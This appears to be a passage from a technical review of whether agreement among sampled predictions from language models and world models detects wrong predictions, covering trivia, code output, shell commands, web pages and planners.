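The sampling temperature affects how often all the samples agree on a wrong answer. If a single token decides between two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will give the likelier answer about 21 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the likelier answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 samples will give it about 83 per cent of the time. At a higher temperature, the samples would therefore disagree on some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count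 as self-consistent.

They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 and 50, the self-consistent share rises from 14 to 33 per cent.

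Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models. Each test set combined correct answers with only one kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
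| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's performance fell so far largely because of how Tan and colleagues built the test. They selected errors on which the samples agreed, while the samples disagreed on some of the correct answers, so the errors often had lower entropy than the correct answers. The other detectors' drops in performance are more informative, because those methods do not measure disagreement. Even the classifier, which had labelled examples and access to the model's internal state, did worse on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes these errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

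### When 80 per cent agreement means little

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared the agreement share with whether the majority answer was correct on harder questions. These came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. Each run drew 50 answers to a question at a temperature of 1, for 265,000 samples in total.

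The two were positively correlated for every model and prompt, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the results on GPQA.

| Model | Majority answers that were wrong | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
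| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

An agent that trusted GPT-4.1 only when at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed would have cut its error rate from 52 to 48 per cent. With GPT-4.1 mini and step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have cut it from 42 to 28 per cent. The largest model's samples agreed most often, but it was no more accurate than the mini version on the same questions.

Many of these errors were not due to chance in sampling. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 found that at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed and no more than 30 per cent were correct. Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35 per cent of the questions. A few questions may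 also have wrong answer keys. World models that write free text cannot favour an option letter, so the 48 per cent may be too pessimistic for them.

Agreement was more informative on AIME, where the correlations were 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA, where they were 0.20 to 0.38. Wrong answers are more likely to differ from each other when the answer is an integer than when it is one of four options. Predictions about `mv` are closer to the multiple-choice case.

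Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 reached 80 per cent agreement on 88 per cent of the questions and was wrong on 36 per cent of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20 per cent of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. The reliability of agreement thus varies a good deal between models, so an agent's developer would need to measure it for the model in use.

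### Questions that invite a common mistake

TruthfulQA is a hard test because the training text may repeat the common falsehoods that its questions invite. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across the four models tested. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Both averages are low, and the difference is too small to separate individual correct and incorrect answers well.

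The AUROC of 0.58 comes from questions chosen to mislead, so it doesn't indicate typical performance. Similarly, if many shell tutorials wrongly said that `mv` always asks before replacing a file, a world model trained on them might predict a confirmation prompt in every sample.

Classifiers trained on Qwen2-7B's internal activations reached 0.94 on TruthfulQA, but Cho and colleagues tested them on prewritten right and wrong answers rather than on answers the model had generated. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, so a developer could not assume that one trained on trivia would work on shell commands.

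### A ceiling on detection

Errors on which every sample agrees can be measured as a share of all errors or as a share of all unanimous answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the first as about 12 per cent for Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, counting only errors for which ten samples were identical. The second ranged from 14 to 44 per cent across two models and two sets of factual questions in Ma, Pan and colleagues' *Semantic Energy* (2025).

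The share of wrong predictions whose samples all agree limits how many errors any score based on disagreement can catch. Suppose a world model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and 40 of the wrong ones show no disagreement. A gate that stops every prediction with disagreement above zero can catch at most 60 errors, and raising the threshold cannot increase that number.

The AUROC has a ceiling too. In the best case, all 900 correct predictions have zero disagreement. The 60 errors with some disagreement then score higher than every correct prediction, and the other 40 tie with all of them. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is

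$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

If only 70 per cent of the correct predictions have zero disagreement, the 40 silent errors tie with those and score below the other 30 per cent. The ceiling then falls to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.74$.

In the best case, the agent acts on 940 predictions, of which 40, or 4.3 per cent, are wrong. In the case with more disagreement, the gate stops 270 correct predictions along with the 60 errors, so the agent acts on 670, of which 6.0 per cent are wrong. The agent can't reduce either error rate by ranking the remaining predictions, because they all have the same score.

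Drawing more samples helps expose unanimous errors only when the model gives the wrong outcome a probability slightly below 1. If that probability is 0.98, ten samples will all agree about 82 per cent of the time and 50 samples about 36 per cent. If it is almost exactly 1, no practical number of samples will produce a disagreement. Extra samples will also produce more disagreement on correct predictions.

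### Semantic energy

Ma and colleagues try to separate right from wrong answers within the unanimous group using logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes its token probabilities. If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 10 and 5, the first has a probability of 0.993. Logits of 20 and 15 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The probabilities therefore don't reflect the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues propose that this level tends to be higher on material that the model learned well.

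Their method groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then averages the negative logits of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within a group, and divides by the total number of samples $n$:

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z\big(x_t^{(i)}\big),$$

where $C$ is the group, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $z$ is the logit of the chosen token. If all the samples agree and their average logit is 20 for one prompt and 12 for another, the energies are −20 and −12. The second prompt has the higher uncertainty score, although the entropy is zero for both.

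Ma and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, two open models, on TriviaQA and a set of factual questions in Chinese. Over all questions, its AUROC was 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher than that of semantic entropy. On questions where every sample agreed, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy.

These gains are useful but modest. In the example with 1,000 predictions, ranking the tied ones with an AUROC of 0.63, about the average of the four results, would raise the best case from 0.80 to about 0.85. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, because training does not directly fix their level. The method also needs the logits themselves, which can't be recovered from token probabilities and may not be available to an agent that uses a hosted model.

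### Comparison with a second model

A second model can expose an error that the first model repeats, as long as it does not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore gave the first model's answers to a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations. The final score is a weighted average of the outputs of this classifier and the one trained on the first model's activations.

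On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. Some of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The 70B model's classifier reached 0.874 by itself. The method also needs labelled examples and access to the second model's activations.

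Ding's results suggest that models' errors are less independent. On GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, the two chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. Chance would have produced matches in 27 to 38 per cent of cases, and the excess for Opus was not statistically significant. These rates are higher than the 9.6 per cent partly because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. Even so, GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly half of the 46 questions, and Haiku and Sonnet each shared about four in ten of those wrong answers. Having only four options also leaves less room for models to make different mistakes.

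A second model could expose about 36 of the 40 silent errors in the example if the overlap were 9.6 per cent, and 24 if it were 40 per cent. It would also raise false alarms. If it were wrong on 10 per cent of the 900 predictions that the first model got right, the agent would have to investigate 90 correct predictions.

Long predictions may need an outside check even more. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared models' token probabilities with a stronger model's as the models wrote long factual answers. After a model wrote one unsupported claim, its uncertainty soon fell, but its probabilities differed from the stronger model's for longer. In four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. If a predicted terminal screen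 begins with a false path, later lines may repeat it with little disagreement between samples. Chakrabarti's comparison of semantic entropy covers only wrong claims, so it does not show how much worse the measure becomes at separating them from correct ones.

### Does reinforcement learning make samples agree more?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences or solve problems. Several studies found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, makes its samples more alike. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that samples steadily became less diverse in both meaning and style during this training.

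*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that this loss of variety spreads from questions the model has solved to those it has not. If it affected only correct answers, it would not harm error detection and might even help, since a split among the samples would be a clearer sign of an error. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using 256 responses per question. The entropy of the final answers fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the original model almost never solved. On harder questions, the trained models often settled on wrong answers.

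*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) connects the narrowing to semantic entropy. On 40 per cent of 790 TruthfulQA questions, ten samples from a model trained on human preferences all fell into one group. Entropy is zero for all of these questions, so among them it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group was 1.0 per cent before instruction training and 28.5 per cent after it.

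The size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained. In one series of models, the share was zero at the start, 1.5 per cent after training on example answers, and 4.0 per cent after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. In Tulu 3, which combines that method with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the share was only 0.5 per cent. Liu's evidence therefore points to preference training, more than reinforcement learning in general, as the cause. Using a looser rule to group answers also raised the 40 per cent figure to 79 per cent.

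The case that reinforcement learning weakens the warning is incomplete, because the mathematics studies show that wrong answers become less varied but do not report how well disagreement detects errors before and after training. Developers who train a world model with reinforcement learning can measure this directly by sampling predictions for the same held-out actions from the versions before and after training, then comparing the share of wrong predictions that are unanimous. If that share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the ceiling on the AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80, even if overall accuracy improves.

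## Does disagreement reveal wrong predictions of what code will do?

In Python 3, `round(2.5)` returns 2 because Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one. Many people expect 3. A model that predicts the result is making an outcome prediction, in which the state is the program with its input and the action is running it. If six of ten samples give 2 and four give 3, the split is a warning. If all ten give 3, the prediction is wrong but there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

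Agreement on a correct result can also mislead. `round(3.5)` returns 4 whether halves round up or to the nearest even number, so a model that has wrongly learned to round halves up may give ten correct samples for `round(3.5)` and ten wrong ones for `round(2.5)`.

Small programs like this are the cleanest test of whether disagreement reveals wrong outcome predictions. The program is deterministic, and the prompt contains all of its code and input. Python can check whether two predicted values are equal, so differences in wording can be removed without an entailment model. Little ambiguity remains, though the prompt has to name the Python version because Python 2 returned 3.0 for the same call. Disagreement can then come only from the model's own failings. Tomov and colleagues' result for questions with one correct answer therefore applies, and any disagreement means that the model gave the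 true result a probability below 1.

### Predicting a result directly or line by line

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, a widely used benchmark for this task. They had Code Llama 34B, an open model for writing code, generate about 102,000 short Python functions with inputs. They ran the functions to get the true outputs, removed functions with imports, randomness, side effects or floating-point arithmetic, and picked 800 of the rest at random. The ban on floating-point arithmetic would exclude `round(2.5)`. One function in the benchmark strips any "a"s from the end of a string and then any "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" when the first step runs. GPT-4 predicted "xxxx" instead.

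A model can state the result directly or first write a trace, which records the variables as each line runs. For a function that sets `y = x + 1` and returns `y`, a trace with the input 3 would show `x` as 3, then `y` as 4, then the returned value 4. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to predict in different ways and tested them on CRUXEval.

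| How the model predicts the output | Accuracy | Average lines predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 37.8% | – |
| States the result directly | 49.3% | – |
| Writes out all variables after each line | 78.7% | 10.8 |
| Keeps only the current state and updates it line by line | 73.3% | 8.3 |
| Same, but may jump up to ten lines ahead | 60.8% | 2.9 |

Writing a trace helped far more than training the model to give the result directly. A trace would do little for `round(2.5)`, because all the difficulty is in a single step.

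Meta applied the same idea on a larger scale in its Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. *CWM* (2025) reports that the training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions and that the model scored 94.3 per cent on CRUXEval output prediction. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) had the model write full traces of up to 8,000 tokens and measured 85.0 per cent. A different prompt or token limit may explain the gap.

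### Where a code world model fails

Strings made up 46 per cent of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73 per cent of the wrong predictions that Rahmani found, not counting traces that ran out of tokens. These figures imply an error rate of roughly 23 per cent on strings and 7 per cent on everything else. A rule that flagged every string output would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.66 without any sampling. A disagreement score for this model would have to beat that to be worth the extra computation.

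Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another to separate the effect of data type from that of program structure. With five nested functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data, the model got all 70 test cases right. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75 per cent for two nested functions to 25 per cent for five. The model averaged 95.3 per cent on the same string functions one at a time, so if its errors were independent, its accuracy for five nested functions would have been about 79 per cent.

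Rahmani attributes this to how the model divides text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but the characters in `a-.-.b` are grouped differently, so that token does not appear. A model asked to split the string at `-.` may then fail to find the separator.

Predictions fail in another way on long programs. Rahmani tested the model on programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. Usually the model had miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy was still 90 per cent after 128 shuffles.

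These two kinds of failure should look different under repeated sampling. The prompt has the same tokens every time, so if the model fails to find a separator in one sample, it may fail in all ten, producing a self-consistent error. A copying slip can happen at a different line in each sample, and five variables can end up in 120 different orders, so the wrong results would rarely match. Disagreement should therefore reveal the copying slips but miss many of the string errors. This is a conjecture, because Rahmani measured accuracy, not agreement.

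### Do sampled outputs agree when they are wrong?

Few studies appear to have tested this question directly. None of the works on output prediction discussed here reports an AUROC for disagreement among sampled outputs, or accuracy at each level of agreement. Gu and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They drew ten samples per task from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, and all ten were wrong on 54 of the 800 output tasks.

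That count limits how many errors a disagreement score could have missed. GPT-4 was right 81.9 per cent of the time, so about 1,450 of its 8,000 answers were wrong, assuming that both figures come from the same samples. The 54 tasks account for 540 of these. The other 900 or so came from tasks on which at least one sample was right, so the samples must have disagreed. At most 37 per cent of the wrong answers could therefore have come from tasks on which all the samples agreed.

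The true share is probably lower, since ten wrong answers may not all be the same. But Gu and colleagues describe two tasks where the wrong answers must have been the same, because only two answers were possible. In one, the function checks whether "uMeGndkGh" ends in "kG". It does not, but GPT-4 consistently answered that it does. In the other, the function returns "Half Life" for every number between 0 and 1,000 and "Not found" for all others. For the input 6173, GPT-4 consistently chose "Half Life", even after the researchers made small changes to the code. Other models sometimes got both tasks right, which supports comparing answers with a second model.

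These figures don't measure false alarms. If GPT-4's samples also disagreed on many tasks where the most common answer was right, a gate that stopped at any disagreement would often stop unnecessarily. GPT-4 is also an old model, and reasoning models may have a different ratio of scattered to repeated errors.

Step-by-step reasoning may also affect how much the samples disagree. Gu and colleagues found that it widened the gap between how often a model is right on one attempt and how often it is right at least once in five, and they suggest that it makes the outputs more varied. An agreement share of 0.8 may therefore mean something different for a model that reasons first than for one that answers directly.

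The best current models make too few errors on CRUXEval for a precise test of whether disagreement reveals them. *CodeMind* (2024, since updated) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is right on 98.5 per cent of the tasks, which leaves 12 errors. If the model gave the same wrong answer in every sample for three of those 12, the true share of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

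More realistic code gives researchers more prediction errors to study. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) found that output-prediction performance was 52.22 per cent lower on code from real projects than on CRUXEval. It attributes the drop to functions that depend on one another, calls to third-party libraries, and compound or custom data types. Such types also complicate the equality check, because two objects with the same contents may count as unequal unless the programmer has defined how to compare them.

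### What likelihood and stated confidence show

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used another measure of uncertainty, the likelihood a model assigns to its own predictions. One of their models predicts a program's state between one and ten lines ahead. As the distance grows, both its accuracy and this likelihood fall, which they regard as a sign that the model's confidence is calibrated.

The evidence is weaker than that, because it consists of averages at each distance. Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time one line ahead and 65 per cent ten lines ahead, and the likelihood it assigns to a prediction depends only on the distance. Average accuracy and average likelihood would fall together, but among predictions ten lines ahead the AUROC would be 0.5, so the likelihoods would not help an agent choose between two of them.

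Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tested how well likelihood works for choosing between individual predictions. When the model could jump ahead by different distances, the program followed whichever prediction had the highest likelihood, and reached the correct output for 60.8 per cent of functions. The researchers then searched the same model's predictions for a correct path, using the true states as a guide, and found one for 70.3 per cent. So for about one function in ten, the model had produced a correct path but choosing by likelihood missed it. They treat the search only as an upper bound, since an agent that already knew the true states would not need to predict them.

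Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, asked six models for an answer and a percentage confidence, at a temperature of 0. On CRUXEval outputs, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score of 0.017, compared with 0.257 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.477 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of the difference may reflect accuracy alone, since a model that is right 98 per cent of the time and always states 98 per cent confidence would score about 0.02.

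They also rescaled the percentages to fit each model's observed accuracy. Compared with a constant guess, the rescaled confidence reduced the squared error by 1 to 11 per cent, so it carried little information about which answers were wrong. A fresh copy of the model, given only the question and the answer, did better in some cases. Its rescaled ratings reduced the error by 28 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 20 per cent for Qwen3-14B, but by almost nothing for Qwen3-1.7B. Each rating was for a single answer, so there is no measure of sampling disagreement to compare it with.

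### Why results on written code don't settle the question

Far more studies measure disagreement among programs that a model has written, as Code-MUE does. These programs are attempts to solve a task, and they can differ because the model misunderstood the task or made a mistake in the code. Running them shows what each one does but not what it should do. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) identifies this as the oracle problem in software testing, the difficulty of automatically determining whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Output prediction avoids this problem because running the given program produces the right answer.

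Writing a program and predicting what it will do are easy to confuse when researchers vote on outputs. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) sampled 64 programs for each programming problem, ran them on test inputs and took the most common output as the presumed answer. That answer was more reliable when more of the programs agreed. But each output was correct for its program because a computer ran it, so the vote doesn't test whether the model can predict what the code will do. If 40 programs return 7 and 24 return 8, the split reflects uncertainty about which program to write.

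A model can also write a correct program and then mispredict its result. *ReMind* (2025) asked five models to work out the results of their own functionally correct programs, and none got every result right. Each model was more accurate on its own code than on code by the others. An agent that predicts the effect of somebody else's script may therefore be less accurate than it was in tests on its own programs.

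Models repeat errors in both tasks. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe that a single model often generates the same incorrect program repeatedly. When they pooled samples from several models, semantic entropy tracked correctness more closely than it did with samples from one model. Pooling might help with output predictions in the same way.

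Studies of abstention, in which a model withholds doubtful answers, also mostly cover coding tasks other than predicting what code will do. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores, including disagreement among samples, on finding defects, finding security vulnerabilities and writing code. Many scores correlated with correctness, but none worked reliably across all the tasks.

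On a set of programming problems, they report over 70 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent coverage. They do not give the accuracy at full coverage, so we cannot tell how much abstention helped. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 problems and gets 56 right, which is 70 per cent. If all 20 withheld answers were wrong, abstention raised accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent. If 14 of them were right, accuracy was already 70 per cent at full coverage, and withholding answers at random would have done just as well.

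Rathnasuriya and Yang also rescaled the confidence scores for these problems, which lowered one model's Brier score from 0.273 to 0.162. The rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so at a fixed coverage the model still withholds the same answers.

### From functions to shell commands

Gu and colleagues excluded functions with side effects, but `mv` is run only for its side effects and normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If an agent asks its world model what the terminal will show after `mv report.txt archive`, ten samples may all correctly predict an empty response even though the report overwrites another file. To predict the overwrite, the agent has to ask what the folder will contain afterwards.

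A high score on CRUXEval is little evidence that Meta's model can predict changes to files, because the function traces it trained on record local variables but leave out global variables and external side effects. The model also trained on 3 million recorded sessions in which agents edited code and ran shell commands, and it learned to predict some of the replies, but CRUXEval doesn't test that ability.

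Disagreement between samples is also harder to interpret for a shell command than for a function, because the model may know the command but lack a directory listing. The samples can also agree and be wrong because the model has assumed something false about the directory, and tests on self-contained functions cannot reveal this error.

When the prompt includes the output of `ls -F`, the command is like a function with a fixed input, although file permissions and other running programs can still change the result.

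Rahmani's findings about long traces suggest when an agent should stop predicting and check the actual state. An agent about to run one command already knows the command, so the world model cannot miscopy it. A script with a loop brings that risk back because the model has to work out which command runs next. Rahmani also credits the model's accuracy over 128 steps to a complete record of the state after every step. In a shell, the agent gets such a record only by listing the files again, so inspecting the folder between commands is safer than simulating a long sequence from a single listing.

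File names are another likely weak point because they are strings. The shell expression `${file%.txt}` removes an ending from a name, much like the Python string methods that the Code World Model mispredicted. If those errors come from how the model splits text into tokens, ten samples may all give the same wrong file name.

Developers can measure this with the method Gu and colleagues used for functions. They would generate many small folders and commands, run each command in a disposable copy of its folder, and sample ten predictions of the files that remain. Checking which predictions exactly match the actual files would give the accuracy at each level of agreement. Repeating the test without the directory listings would show how many unanimous errors come from the model's assumptions about the folder and how many from faulty knowledge of the command.

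## Does disagreement reveal wrong predictions about web pages, simulated worlds and tool calls?

No published test appears to measure how well disagreement among samples identifies wrong predictions about web pages, simulated worlds or tool calls. World models do predict these outcomes, such as the screen that follows a click on a shopping site or the text that a booking tool returns, and several planning systems already compare repeated predictions of them. The closest evidence on whether disagreement reveals errors comes from a model that predicts the terminal output of machine-learning programs.

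The prediction is normally text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* represents a web page as an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's buttons, links and fields. The reply to a tool call might be the contents of a file or a database record. In a text game, the next state is a description of what the player now sees or holds.

### How accurate are the predictions?

A prediction is easiest to score when the model chooses between two options. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way on recordings of agents using websites and desktop software. Each model was given one observation and the action that followed, then asked which of two observations came next. The wrong option was the most similar-looking observation from the same recording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 77 per cent.

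Guessing would score 50 per cent, so if Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessed whenever it did not know the answer, it knew the answer in about 72 per cent of cases. The breakdown of the results suggests that the test had only 100 questions, which would give each figure a margin of error of seven or eight points. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Disagreement scores are also poorly suited to two-way choices, because all wrong samples give the same answer.

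Mei and colleagues also had the models write complete plans, which are proposed actions, not outcome predictions. A language model judged that 50 to 65 per cent of the plans matched the procedure in a tutorial, compared with 85 to 95 per cent when the models could read retrieved tutorials. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the reference procedures also came from tutorials.

In text games, the model must write the next state itself. GPT-4 was not yet a reliable simulator of small text games, according to the 2024 paper on the ByteSized32 state-prediction benchmark. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 56.83 per cent of next states correctly in SciWorld, a text-based science environment, and 73.08 per cent after seeing three examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s even with examples.

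Average accuracy can hide kinds of action that a model never predicts correctly. *WorldLLM* (2025) restricted a model to the valid next states of a text game and checked whether the true state was among its top three. The true state was never in the top three for four of the six kinds of transition. A majority vote would almost certainly fail on those transitions. Disagreement would warn of the failure only if the model spread its probability over several wrong states, and a ranking doesn't show whether it did.

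### When other people's actions decide the outcome

Many outcomes also depend on what other people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out together. The model predicts the next board from either every player's orders or only one player's. The table gives the percentage of predicted boards that were correct in every detail.

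| Prediction method | All orders known | One player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on recorded games | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5 | 7.5 |
| Assume that every known order succeeds | 51.1 | 7.7 |
| Assume that nothing changes | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The rules of Diplomacy leave nothing to chance, so the fall from 65.1 to 20.8 per cent comes from missing state. Ni and colleagues express the problem as a sum over the other players' possible actions. With $H$ for the history, $a$ for the agent's action, $b$ for everyone else's and $o$ for the outcome,

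$$P(o \mid H, a) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid H, a)\, P(o \mid H, a, b).$$

A model may know the game's rules and still predict the other players badly. An agent can run `ls` to find out what `archive` is, but it can't look up orders that its opponents are keeping secret. In the phases where players' units can collide, no model predicted better than simply carrying out the agent's own orders and assuming that everyone else stays still.

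The loss was smaller on Polymarket, where people trade on whether events will happen. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same an hour later with 65.5 per cent accuracy when given the other traders' orders, and 60.2 per cent without them. Ni and colleagues also compared the predicted probability of an unchanged price with how often prices stayed the same. A smaller fine-tuned model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched the observed frequency over three time spans, while prompted models underestimated how often prices would change. This comparison measures average calibration and doesn't show which individual forecasts were wrong.

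Ni and colleagues' two versions of the task would work well for testing disagreement between samples. Supplying all the orders is like adding a directory listing to the `mv` prompt. If samples disagree without the orders but agree with them, the disagreement came from missing state. Ni and colleagues report accuracy for both versions, but not agreement between samples.

### Why free text is harder to score than code

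A prediction of a Python function's return value is either right or wrong, but a predicted page or board can be mostly right. Copying the current Diplomacy board as the prediction gets 1.7 per cent of boards exactly right, but it scores 81.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives credit for each correctly placed unit. A model can therefore score highly without predicting any of the changes.

The same problem affects disagreement scores. Suppose a page has 100 elements and a click changes three of them. Two predictions that differ on all three still match on the other 97, so a score based on overall similarity would show almost perfect agreement. Strict matching has the opposite fault, because it treats two terminal screens as different even if only a timestamp differs. An exact-match score can also hide large differences in how wrong predictions are. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests predictions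 of changing grids. On 84 grids that Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both got wrong, Kimi's typical prediction had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax's had 67.

Samples can disagree because some of the content is impossible to know in advance. If an agent asks a tool to open a file, ten samples may contain ten invented versions of its text. Their entropy is then at the maximum, even though all ten correctly predict that the tool will return the file without an error. The model trained in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* avoids part of this problem by describing what the next state means and leaving out details such as item numbers. When the next state is a customer's reply, the model's reasoning includes several plausible replies before it outputs one. Its samples may differ because customers differ, so scoring each sample against the one recorded reply would count reasonable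 predictions as errors.

*Gecko* (2026), a simulator of tool replies, measures whether the simulated replies support the right conclusion instead of comparing their text with real replies. A language model judged whether an agent had completed its task, using either real or simulated replies. It recognised 96.7 per cent of successful runs with real replies and 91.3 per cent with simulated ones, and caught 87.5 per cent of failures with either. This method treats replies as equivalent if they support the same decision, but it evaluates a whole task and doesn't identify which reply was wrong.

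Live web pages also change by themselves, so a price, an advertisement or the number of seats left may differ between the prediction and the click. Researchers can run a Python function again and get the same result, but they usually can't return a live site to its earlier state. A single recording therefore doesn't show whether a prediction was wrong or described another result that could easily have occurred.

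### Planning systems that use the spread

PlanU, the planner by Deng and colleagues, is designed to separate the model's variability from chance in the environment. It builds a search tree with a node for each action and, below it, a node for each state that followed. A text encoder turns state descriptions into lists of numbers, and PlanU treats descriptions with similar numbers as the same state, which removes much of the variation in wording. The remaining variation is in the rewards that follow an action, which PlanU stores as a set of quantiles instead of a single average.

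PlanU's stock task pairs a risky stock, which pays 1 with probability 0.6, with a safe one that always pays 0.9. With ten quantiles, the risky stock would have four at 0 and six at 1, for an average of 0.6. The safe stock would have all ten at 0.9, so PlanU should choose it. A planner that kept only the most frequent outcome would predict a profit of 1 from the risky stock and choose it instead.

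PlanU picks the action with the highest value of

$$\psi[Z(s,a)] + c\, \frac{r(s)}{N(s,a)},$$

where $Z$ is the set of quantiles, $r$ is a bonus for unfamiliar states, $N$ counts how often the search has tried the action, and $c$ is a constant. By default $\psi$ is the average, so the spread does not directly affect the choice. Deng and colleagues also describe a version that adds the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In both versions, the next states come from the environment and not from the model's predictions. PlanU's results are therefore evidence about planning under chance, but they can't show whether disagreement reveals a wrong predicted state.

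#### Counting predicted transitions in a laboratory

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (Karpodinis and Kalles, 2026) uses predicted states in a planner for a simulated laboratory where students practise experiments. A language model generates many transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a judgment of 1 for plausible or 0 for implausible. A program groups the transitions that share a state and action, counts the next states in a table, and calculates a plausibility score from the judgments. It treats entries with middling scores as ambiguous and leaves them out when it looks for rules.

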